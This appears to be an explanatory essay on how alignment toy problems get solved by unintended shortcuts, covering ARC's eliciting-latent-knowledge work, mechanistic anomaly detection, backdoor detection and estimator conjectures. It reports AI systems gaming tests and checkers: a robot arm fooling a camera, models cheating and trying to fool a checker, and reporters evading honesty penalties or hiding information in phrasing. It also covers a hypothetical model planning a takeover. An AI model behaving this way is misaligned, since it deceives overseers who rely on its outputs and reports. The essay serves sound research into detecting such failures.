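# How toy problems for AI alignment get solved by unintended shortcuts

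## What the toy problems are for, and what counts as a shortcut

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Researchers often work on toy problems, which are small, simplified problems meant to isolate one difficulty of a larger one, such as a tiny neural network in place of a commercial model or a grid of coloured squares in place of a building. The designer of a toy problem usually knows the answer already and expects that finding it will require a certain kind of method. Often someone finds the answer with an easier method, and the designer then has to decide what can be learned from the solution.

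The larger difficulties are hard to study directly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mostly on theory, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worried that an alignment method good enough for human-level AI might fail soon after AI passed that level, and that researchers might get no clear warning until the risk was very close. Other failures may already exist but be too rare to observe. A model that misbehaves on one input in a billion will almost always pass a test of a million inputs. Misbehaviour can also stay hidden if the model interferes with the instruments that would have recorded it.

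So researchers deliberately create small failures to study. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain, in natural settings, a model that reasons abnormally or deceptively. A backdoor is a hidden change in a model's behaviour, and a trigger is the part of an input that activates it. For example, a checkerboard patch can make an image classifier answer "airplane" whatever the picture shows. Whoever plants the backdoor knows which inputs contain the trigger, so they can count how many a detector catches. In the analogy in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a model without backdoors stands for a model that stays aligned in every situation, and a defence against backdoors stands for a method of telling one internal process from another. ARC has also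 studied backdoor defence as a game between an attacker and a defender.

### The diamond and the cameras

Most of the vocabulary comes from a story in the 2021 report. Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. An AI system runs the actuators because the useful sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow. The system's core is a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people, with the diamond on its pedestal.

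A plan that stops the robber leads to that footage, but so does a plan that lets the diamond be stolen and either leaves a fake in its place or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. A judge who sees only the footage will give both plans the same score, which gives the search no basis for favoring the one that protects the diamond.

A crude version of this has happened. In a short talk, *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) recalled an OpenAI experiment in which researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle might well have fixed this. Christiano and colleagues considered adding cameras to the vault too, but were not satisfied with that solution. More cameras may stop helping once the plans become sophisticated enough, and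 the owner is already in a bad position if they have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

Their alternative starts from the predictor. If it correctly predicts what a doctored camera will show, its computation must somewhere represent the fact that the camera was doctored. The report calls the problem of extracting that information eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The obvious approach is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. But two different reporters fit those cases. One translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers on the simple cases, so the training data cannot favour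 the first. When a theft is too clever for a human observer to detect, the second reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

The Alignment Research Center's next proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, examines the reasons for the predictor's forecasts instead of using questions. It starts with a set of cases in which the diamond appears safe on camera because it is safe. The researcher looks for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases, and treats it as the normal reason. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for a new input, the researcher checks whether the same explanation still applies and flags the input if it doesn't.

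A mechanism is the internal process by which a system produces a given output. An explanation, in ARC's sense, is an account of why a particular computation, run on a particular range of inputs, produces a regular pattern of outputs, and it refers only to the model's weights and the properties of the inputs. "The model predicts diamonds because it was trained to match reality" is true, but it isn't an explanation in this sense because it applies equally to the honest forecast and the tampered one. An explanation may also fall well short of a proof. ARC could not say how far short, because it had no adequate formal notion of explanation when it made the proposal, and attempts to score explanations have had their own problems.

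An explanation that normally holds can fail on a single input. Suppose the picture normally stays the same because the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but because the robber made sure it would. The explanation fails here because its step "the arrangement of atoms stayed as it was" is false.

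Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging inputs on which a model gives a normal-looking output for an abnormal internal reason. Let $f$ be the model followed by some numerical property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let $D$ be a set of trusted inputs on which $f$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, we check how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ can be explained by the same reasons that explain the variation on $D$. If a large part is left unexplained, some other mechanism is at work.

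### Odd inputs and odd reasons

Ordinary anomaly detection, which is much older, checks the product. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, gave the interviewer Daniel Filan the example of a factory that measures each widget it makes and throws out any that lies several standard deviations from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks how the machine made the widget. Either method can flag a case that the other passes. In another of Xu's examples, a model that learned addition in training receives larger numbers than it has ever seen and adds them by the same algorithm. A good mechanistic detector should not flag this case, because only the input is new.

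For the opposite case, the Alignment Research Center proposed a toy problem in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. A small pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 200 steps to get from a sensor at (25, 25) to another at (75, 75). In every training example where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has triggered both. In the test case, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The sensor readings are identical, so only the model's internal processing could reveal the difference.

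Neyman had two objections to detecting anomalies by looking for outliers among a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A naive outlier test gives equal weight to every direction in the space of activations, though some hardly affect what the model does. The abnormality may also lie in a combination of activations, such as the product of three, that a simple test will miss. Instead of using activations, Keenan and colleagues perturb the model's weights many times and measure whether its error on the new input rises and falls together with its error on trusted examples. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, the same perturbations should affect both errors. On BackdoorBench, a benchmark for backdoor defences in image models, the method reached an average effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, against 0.83 for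 the next best. Those attacks are planted backdoors, though, and Keenan and colleagues call their evidence on other kinds of anomaly preliminary.

Deciding what counts as "the same reason" is harder than these examples suggest. Filan asked about a model that checks the date every day and plans to take over on day 50, when training covers only the first 40 days. The question was whether anything is new on day 50, since the model had the plan all along. Xu answered that any explanation of the model's good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the date check always came out the same way. On day 50 it comes out differently, so the explanation no longer holds and the detector flags the model. Xu conceded that the detector would also flag a harmless model whose training data ended in 2023 the first time it read a date in 2024.

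The same problem arises in the diamond story. If nobody attempted a robbery during training, then an ingenious defence that saves the diamond is also a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera, and a detector may flag it as it would flag sabotage. The Alignment Research Center sketched a solution that adds a pressure plate under the diamond as a second sensor. After a successful defence, the camera image and the plate reading share a cause, which is that the diamond is in place, but after tampering they do not. The proposal depended on a theory of explanation that did not yet exist.

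Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by one staff member, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan that is mostly on hold, and states that nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. Anyone who builds a toy problem around the idea therefore has to replace "abnormal reason" with something definite, such as the presence of a trigger, and a solver can then target that substitute instead.

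### The intended route and the three kinds of shortcut

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) remarked of its own glider problem that if the aim is only to tell one glider from two, training a classifier to separate the cases should work. The exercise is worth doing only if the solver tells them apart by detecting a change of mechanism. Detecting that change is the intended route, meaning the kind of reasoning or method the designer wanted a solution to need. A shortcut is a method that meets the stated success condition without taking the intended route.

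The word "shortcut" has a narrower meaning in machine learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define it as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so it did no better than guessing once the positions changed. A shortcut in a toy problem need not fail like that. It may work on every instance anyone could write down, and the designer may still learn nothing about explanation from it, so the definition above is about how the problem gets solved and doesn't require later failure. That definition depends heavily on what the designer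 intended, and Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", since shape, position and the number of white pixels all separate the original stars from the original moons.

A solution can meet a problem's success condition without giving the understanding the problem was meant to produce. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) describes problems about lattice paths that run from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner without dipping below the diagonal. A 3 by 3 grid has five such paths. The solver must give each path a number so that one path gets 0, two get 1, one gets 2 and one gets 3, and the same rule must produce the right counts on grids of every size. Counting the whole cells between the path and the diagonal works, and it explains what the counts mean. But a solver can also list the five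 paths in any order, assign them the numbers 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and do the same with the required numbers for each larger grid. This guarantees the right counts without explaining them.

Shortcuts come about in three ways, and it matters to the solver's reputation which one is in play.

King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then his food turned to gold. His request had a loophole, meaning that its wording permitted something he did not want. A solver can reach such an outcome in good faith. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines benchmarks in which an AI agent must follow a written policy, and looks for clauses that fail to cover a case, contradict one another, or rely on an undefined concept. Before attributing an agent's failure to the wording, the audit checks whether the agent relied on a particular clause, whether that clause is ambiguous or fails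 to cover the case, and whether a competent person could defensibly have made the same decision.

When the shortcut is a legitimate, simple algorithm that the designer overlooked, the problem's wording is fine. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student, Bob, who memorises the history book the night before the exam and does very well on questions such as how many elephants Hannibal had. His answers are correct and he has broken no rule, but the examiner was mistaken about what the questions required. Experimenters make the same mistake with animals. Rats in one experiment found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, but they seemed to be using fine differences of colour, which was surprising given their poor colour vision. The ability disappeared when the researchers controlled for odour.

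A student who copies someone else's homework is cheating on the score, because the mark goes up although the student has not done the task under any fair reading of it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) groups the copied homework with Midas as behaviour that meets the literal specification without the intended outcome. It is still useful for someone judging an entry to separate them, because the copier knows what the teacher wanted.

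AI systems can cheat on a problem even when they are able to recognize cheating. Cainelli and colleagues received proposed solutions to 21 of their problems from OpenAI's internal models, and at least 4 of the 21 relied on cheating, although the instructions explained what would count as cheating. The publicly available model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, correctly classified all 102 submissions in a specially written set, half of them honest and half disguised cheats. Yet the same model often cheated when they ran it on the problems themselves, and its reasoning traces frequently showed it giving up on a problem as too hard and looking for ways to fool the checker.

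Whether a shortcut counts as cheating or as exploiting a loophole depends on what the designer wrote down. In that benchmark, a program that hands out 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 in arbitrary order is cheating, because the problem statement requires a natural rule and rules out arbitrary assignments. If the statement had required only numbers with the right counts, the same program would have exploited a loophole, and the designer would have been at fault.

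## Writing the problem down: can a score express the demand for an explanation?

If the wording of a problem decides what counts as a loophole, the obvious remedy is to word the problem better. The Alignment Research Center has spent about five years looking for a condition that a real explanation of a system would meet and a shortcut would not. It has tried penalties on dishonest models, prize questions in linear algebra, a measure of how surprising a fact remains after it is explained, and a test of whether a method can outperform random sampling.

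### Builder and breaker

In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues used a game between two roles in place of a formal success condition. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, the part of the system that answers questions about the diamond. A breaker then describes a possible world in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder may argue that the world makes no sense, or that training would produce an honest reporter after all. If the argument fails, the builder has to propose something else. One coherent counterexample is enough to defeat a proposal, however unlikely, because the aim was a method that works in the worst case.

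The breaker has to meet a standard too, and borderline cases don't count. The reporter's answer must be plainly wrong about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the model must understand the question and know the correct answer. A case would qualify if the model correctly predicted footage of a fake diamond while the reporter answered that the diamond was still there.

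In the report's usual test case, the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's might have one for what occupies each point in space. Christiano and colleagues call the honest reporter the direct translator because it converts the predictor's variables into the human's. They call the dishonest one the human simulator because it runs the human's net on the predicted video.

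The first proposals tried to separate the two with better training data. Suppose one person operates the vault and tries to fool an onlooker, and the operator's answers become the labels. A reporter that imitates the onlooker makes mistakes, because the onlooker may think of software vulnerabilities 12, 17 and 90 when the operator exploited number 9. But a reporter that checks all hundred vulnerabilities a human could think of gets every label right and still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows. If AI assistants teach the operator new physics, the breaker can choose an attack based on something that gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, can learn with less computation than AI-assisted science needs.

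Later proposals scored the reporter on how it works as well as on its answers. One was to penalize complexity, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. This fails as the predictor grows, because translation gets more complex and simulation does not. A penalty on computing time fails if the training cases are easy to reason about, although Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less conclusive than the others.

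Another penalty relies on the order in which the predictor works things out. The footage comes last, so a reporter that needs it should have to wait longer than one that looks up the diamond. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and decides later whether to steal it. What the person will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is, so the dishonest reporter can answer first. A further proposal was to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, since the human simulator needs only a predictor's video. A dishonest reporter can get around this by checking whether it is attached to the predictor it was trained with, and answering nonsense if it isn't.

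In early 2022 ARC invited the public to play the builder. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes. One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the real situation, since a human simulator gives identical answers whenever the footage is identical. A reporter can satisfy this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the footage. Other proposals rewarded answers that help a second AI system with some task, but a reporter can earn this reward by hiding useful information in its phrasing.

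Each of these scores measured a property that was supposed to accompany honesty, such as brevity, speed or sensitivity to the facts, and the breaker found a dishonest reporter with the same property. A designer can run the same game on a draft problem before anyone writes code. The game's weakness is that someone has to decide whether a counterexample succeeds, and ARC admitted that awarding the prizes took many fuzzy judgment calls.

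### A prize for two formal questions

ARC's next prize depended much less on judgment. It concerned positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric matrices $M$ with $v^T M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. Every covariance matrix has this property, because $v^T M v$ is the variance of some combination of the variables, which can't be negative. If some entries of such a matrix are missing, the known entries limit the values the missing ones can take. For example, if the first variable is almost identical to the second and the second to the third, the missing covariance between the first and third can't be strongly negative.

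The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for the answer to either of two questions:

1. Given $m$ entries of an $n \times n$ matrix, including the diagonal, can an algorithm decide in time $\tilde{O}(nm)$ whether the gaps can be filled to make the matrix positive semidefinite?
2. Given a matrix $A$ and $m$ entries of $AA^T$, can an algorithm find some positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with those entries, also in time $\tilde{O}(nm)$?

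The tilde allows extra factors in the running time that grow only as powers of logarithms of $n$, the largest entry and the precision $\varepsilon$. An algorithm could treat a matrix as positive semidefinite if no eigenvalue was below $-\varepsilon$. A proof that the task is hard under any assumption already in the literature would also have won.

The questions came from ARC's work on explanations. ARC wanted an estimator that could use partial knowledge of a network to make a best guess at quantities such as the variance of its output, without ever implying a negative variance in any direction.

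Nobody answered either question within the three months. The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial awards of $500: one to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, one to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for an analysis, and one to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the problem to computing a certain matrix norm. ARC guessed that the running time could be made to depend polynomially on the precision, but not logarithmically, which is what it had asked for.

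Angell (2024), in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*, then found solutions of the polynomial kind. Angell wrote both questions as semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems over positive semidefinite matrices, with the known entries as constraints. For the first question the algorithm works on a companion problem whose objective is zero at the starting point. If the algorithm ever reaches a point with a negative value, no completion exists. After about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds without one, a completion exists to within the precision. The total time is

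$$\tilde{O}\left(\min\{nm/\varepsilon,\; m/\varepsilon^{3/2}\}\right),$$

and the second question takes somewhat longer, with terms in $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ and $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$. The difference from the prize condition is large in practice. When $\varepsilon$ shrinks from a hundredth to a millionth, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ triples and $1/\varepsilon$ grows ten-thousandfold.

Angell states which part of the condition this misses, and anyone can check. The questions were clear, but by then the Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer wanted the property they formalised. ARC had concluded that a natural estimator probably would not avoid negative variances in every direction at once, and decided to require only that it avoid one in a particular direction when given a proof for that direction. Neyman had similarly proved that no fast estimator can meet ARC's other requirements and also respect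 every general proof that a quantity is never negative, unless P and PP, two complexity classes generally thought to differ, are equal.

### Keeping up with random sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on $N$ random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposed sampling as the standard for judging explanations. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimator that works from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time.

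The post begins with a version that does not work. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with parameters $\theta$ that turns a string of bits $x$ into a number. For every architecture there should be an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ about as long as $\theta$ or shorter, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ the estimator runs in the time that $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network would take, and

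$$\left(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

The estimator must also be mechanistic. The flaw is that $\pi$ can be the answer itself. The average output is a single number, so it fits in the space allowed, and the estimator can copy it from $\pi$ without any explanation.

ARC's repair gives the network a second input, a context $c$, drawn at random, and asks for accuracy on average over contexts:

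$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

Now each context has its own answer. Even with contexts of only a hundred bits, there are too many answers for $\pi$ to list, so $\pi$ must contain information about the network that helps answer questions not yet asked. Designers of toy problems can do the same by drawing the test questions after the solver has committed to a solution.

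The other difficulty is that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Sampling meets the conditions on time and error almost automatically, since ARC took both from the performance of sampling, so only the condition that the estimator be mechanistic demands an explanation. In ARC's example, a crude argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output of a network with $n$-bit inputs, and the estimator then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would answer 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer $100/2^n$, because it has learned only those hundred outputs and has no structural reason to think the others are similar. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator may answer 1 only once it has that explanation.

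As a rough test, the 2025 post suggested checking whether an algorithm avoids random sampling altogether. The later overview by an Alignment Research Center staff member is less strict, and allows an estimator to choose at random which parts of a system to examine, provided it never assumes that the unexamined parts resemble the examined ones. This rule also applies inside the network, so if two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, the estimator is not allowed to conclude that they are correlated in general. A person can usually tell whether an algorithm follows the rule by reading it, but nobody has turned the rule into a score that a program could compute.

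For networks with random weights, the principle has held up well. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers). Their estimator starts from the known distribution of inputs and computes summary statistics of the activations one layer at a time, without running any input through the network. These statistics are means, covariances and higher-order versions of them called cumulants. To reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in a network of width $n$, sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while the new method takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved the new method's rate for wide networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions and a small enough $\varepsilon$. In experiments on networks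 with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. ARC has since turned this setup into a public contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

Random weights have no learned structure, though, so the explanation $\pi$ is empty in these cases. Trained networks are a harder test, and ARC has succeeded only with very small ones.

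### Counting surprise

ARC has two ways of scoring a mechanistic estimate. One is the comparison with sampling, which plots squared error against computing time. The other, surprise accounting, is meant to tell when an explanation is complete. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation},$$

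with both terms in bits. The first counts how often the explanation relied on something that just happened to be true. The second measures how unlikely the fact still looks to someone who has the explanation.

The post applies this to a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. There are 256 possible inputs, so with no explanation the total is 256 bits, one for each output that might have been FALSE. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. Since an OR of random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, the total falls to $1 + 256\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 107.25$ bits. Describing a pattern in the placement of the NOT gates takes 15 more bits and lowers the total only to 107.17. Describing the AND and OR gates takes another 7 bits and completes the explanation. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of them must always be TRUE. The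 total is now just the 23 bits needed to state the explanation, because no uncertainty about the outputs remains.

The middle step makes up two thirds of the final explanation but improves the score by less than a tenth of a bit, so an automated search guided by the score would get very little signal to take it. The score also doesn't favour any particular style of explanation. When a network has memorised a list of facts, a lookup table is a good explanation unless another has a lower total.

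A trained network makes a better test than a circuit built for the purpose. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One of the smallest has 10 parameters and two hidden neurons. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, and must give the position of the second-largest (here, the smaller). It is wrong on about one in 13,000 pairs drawn from a normal distribution, and an explanation of the network should account for that error rate.

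ARC built one version of the network by hand, and it never makes a mistake. After reading $x_0$, its two neurons hold $\max(x_0, 0)$ and $\max(-x_0, 0)$. After reading $x_1$, they hold $\max(x_1 - x_0, 0)$ and $\max(x_0 - x_1, 0)$. At most one of these is above zero, and the network can identify the smaller number from which one it is.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with slightly uneven weights. Let $\Delta$ be its score for position 1 minus its score for position 0, which should be negative when $x_1 > x_0$ and positive when $x_0 > x_1$. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge

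$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1, \qquad a_0, a_1 > 0.$$

In four of the wedges, checking which coefficient is larger shows that the sign of $\Delta$ is right everywhere. The other two lie along the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the decision is close, and there the coefficients agree to about one part in $2^{11}$. The network therefore separates the two cases along a slightly tilted line. A slope error of one part in $2^{11}$ turns the line by about $2^{-12}$ radians on each side of the origin, so the wrong answers fill about $2^{-11}$ radians out of the full $2\pi$. Every direction is equally likely for a normally distributed pair, so the error rate is 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or about 1 in 13,000.

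The calculation easily beats sampling on the first score, because it takes a handful of operations and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match it. The second score counts 14 bits for checking the signs of the 10 parameters and the sizes of 4 of them, 4 bits for comparing coefficients in four wedges, and 22 bits for relying on two coincidences of one part in $2^{11}$. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC compares this figure with the amount of optimisation that went into choosing the network, judges that the two plausibly match, and so counts the network as fully understood. That judgement is the weak point, because ARC did not measure the amount of optimisation and argued only that training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

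Checking wedges one by one soon becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. It roughly matched sampling and thinks it more or less understands the network. It has done neither for a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers, though it did find neurons that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest with one number left out. It used these ideas to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. ARC does not count these findings as an explanation, though many researchers would. It could not use them to estimate the trained network's accuracy in a way that competes with sampling.

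Making that estimate is now an open challenge. A method could match one network's accuracy by luck, and since ARC has published the figure, a solver could copy it. ARC therefore recommends adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. The noise blocks the same shortcut that the random context blocked in the matching sampling principle.

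### A formal stand-in for "mechanistic"

Requiring an estimator to match sampling could not replace the word "mechanistic", because sampling itself meets that requirement, but requiring it to strictly beat sampling might have. This hope motivated a conjecture that ARC worked on for about six months in 2026. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on December 4, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that the conjecture is almost certainly false.

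The conjecture concerns cumulative squared error. Roughly, this is what one gets by adding up an estimator's squared error at every budget: one sample's worth of computing, then two, then three, and so on. For random sampling the sum is the variance multiplied by

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots,$$

which grows very slowly (it is only about 14 after a million terms) but has no limit. An estimator whose sum is finite must have errors that shrink slightly faster than sampling's, by roughly a logarithmic factor. ARC conjectured that for any computation with a random input, some mechanistic estimator achieves a finite sum.

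If that were true, researchers might have found mechanistic estimators by searching for anything with a finite sum. They would not have needed to define "mechanistic", and AI systems would have had a purely formal target, which they are much better at working towards. ARC got good early results, finding estimators with finite sums for the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, for the value of a contraction of random tensors, and, even in the worst case, for the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations.

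Just as ARC was about to release the work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, in a direct collaboration between the two organisations. ARC verified it in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up values of a random function. Extending the result to ordinary computing time may need an extra assumption that certain problems are hard, so ARC calls its main conjecture "very likely false" rather than disproved. The counterexample sends a starting state through a long series of random maps and reports which half of the range the final state falls in. ARC has not written it up in full, but has published a short summary generated by GPT-6 Astra. The summary is enough for the same model to reproduce a counterexample.

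Anyone who sets formal problems will first want to know whether a counterexample like this exploits a quirk of the wording, because they could then reword the conjecture and carry on. Hilton and colleagues say they understand the counterexample well enough to be confident that it is a fundamental obstacle and not a loophole, so they have stopped prioritizing this line of research. They also say that it does not refute weaker conjectures, including the matching sampling principle, and is only a small piece of evidence against them.

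Even if the conjecture had been true, it would have been an imperfect stand-in for the demand for an explanation because of quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an average from points spread out evenly instead of at random. For a reasonably smooth function of one variable, the error with $N$ such points is of order $1/N$, so the squared error is of order $1/N^2$, and the sum of the squared errors over all $N$ is finite. Hilton and colleagues note that quasi-Monte Carlo estimators often beat random sampling in exactly the sense of the conjecture, yet they aren't mechanistic, because they still assume that the function behaves between the chosen points much as it does at them. A search for finite sums could therefore have turned up estimators that explain nothing. ARC still finds the property a helpful target to give AI systems, and many of its mechanistic estimators have it, but someone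 has to read the estimators those systems produce.

The work took about a person-year, which Hilton and colleagues call a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have moved to conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. Formal statements are the easiest to give to a machine, so much of the work left for people is deciding whether a statement captures what the researchers wanted.

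### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

Everything so far has used inputs that anyone can generate, such as random bits or normally distributed numbers. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because of doubts about its agenda, argued that this avoids the hardest part of the problem. A language model given the word "Barack" continues with "Obama". The reasons lie in American history, but the network contains only the fact that one word usually follows the other. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities, and any workable notion of explanation has to accept some of them unexplained.

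But it can't accept too many brute facts. "The model behaves well whenever we ask it to" is also a pattern in the data, and someone who accepts it as a brute fact can't notice when a model behaves well only while it is being tested. The search for explanations also can't just go as deep as possible. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A score that rewards the deeper explanation would make the search try to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity. That could take more compute than training the model did, and the search might run out of compute before it reached anything to do with deception. Matolcsi saw no plan for a score that would direct the search to the explanations that matter.

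In ARC's first reply, one of its researchers largely conceded the point, saying the question can't be avoided because any realistic application to alignment involves models trained on real data. The researcher still wanted to work out explanations for formal settings first, expecting the problem of data to become more concrete afterwards.

In 2026, ARC gave a bolder reply. It no longer wants to accept any fact about a pure computation without an explanation. For example, an estimator should be able to deduce how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen against a given opponent, and do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games. The estimator may learn by observation only facts about data from an unknown source, and ARC prefers those facts to be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated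 as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not settle on it. ARC also has less need to decide what deserves explaining, because the explanation describes the structure of the whole network, and the estimator works out unimportant details when a question requires them.

The staff member's overview gives a reason for treating the two kinds of fact differently. Training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world's data to do so. The Alignment Research Center is therefore content to learn about the data from samples. Suppose inputs come from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. An estimator can infer the mean from samples, then use the network's structure to deduce its average output. The squared error is still inversely proportional to the number of samples, but it is smaller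 than the error from running every sample through the network and averaging the outputs.

This reply answers the "Barack" example better than it answers Matolcsi's larger worry. Real text is nothing like a normal distribution with one unknown number, and according to the overview, ARC has spent very little time on the problem in concrete terms. The reply also depends on being able to completely explain purely computational systems, such as the 432-parameter network.

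## Searching for cheap algorithms in problems with a planted answer

An object can meet a success condition for the wrong reason even when the condition is pure arithmetic. Fermat's primality test takes a number $n$ and a smaller number $a$, called the base, and checks whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes for every base, and most composite numbers soon fail. Gordon College's *Primes — Probably*, part of a number theory text, gives the examples of 341 and 645, composite numbers that pass with one base and fail with another, and 561, a composite number that passes with every base.

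561 passes because of its factors, $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. By Fermat's little theorem, if $a$ shares no factor with 561, then $a^2$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, $a^{10}$ on division by 11, and $a^{16}$ on division by 17. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, $a^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by all three primes, and therefore by 561. Carmichael numbers are the composite numbers that pass for every such base, and 561 is the smallest. Stanford's *Carmichael Numbers* gives a short proof that the product of two different primes is never a Carmichael number, so 341, which is $11 \times 31$, had to fail for at least one such base.

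The Rabin–Miller test exposes 561 by looking at how the powers arrive at 1. Since $560 = 16 \times 35$, start from $2^{35}$, which leaves remainder 263 on division by 561, and keep squaring:

$$263 \to 166 \to 67 \to 1.$$

Dividing $67^2$ by 561 leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only numbers from 1 to 560 whose squares leave that remainder, so 561 is composite. We can also use 67 to factor 561, because $67^2 - 1 = 66 \times 68$, and 561 shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68.

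The tester has to pick the bases at random. In *Ours goes to 211*, Alcantarilla Sánchez, Cottaar and colleagues (2026) found Carmichael numbers that pass the Solovay–Strassen test, which is stronger than Fermat's, for all 47 prime bases up to 211. Anyone who always tested with those 47 bases would accept these composite numbers as prime.

### Telling two mechanisms apart

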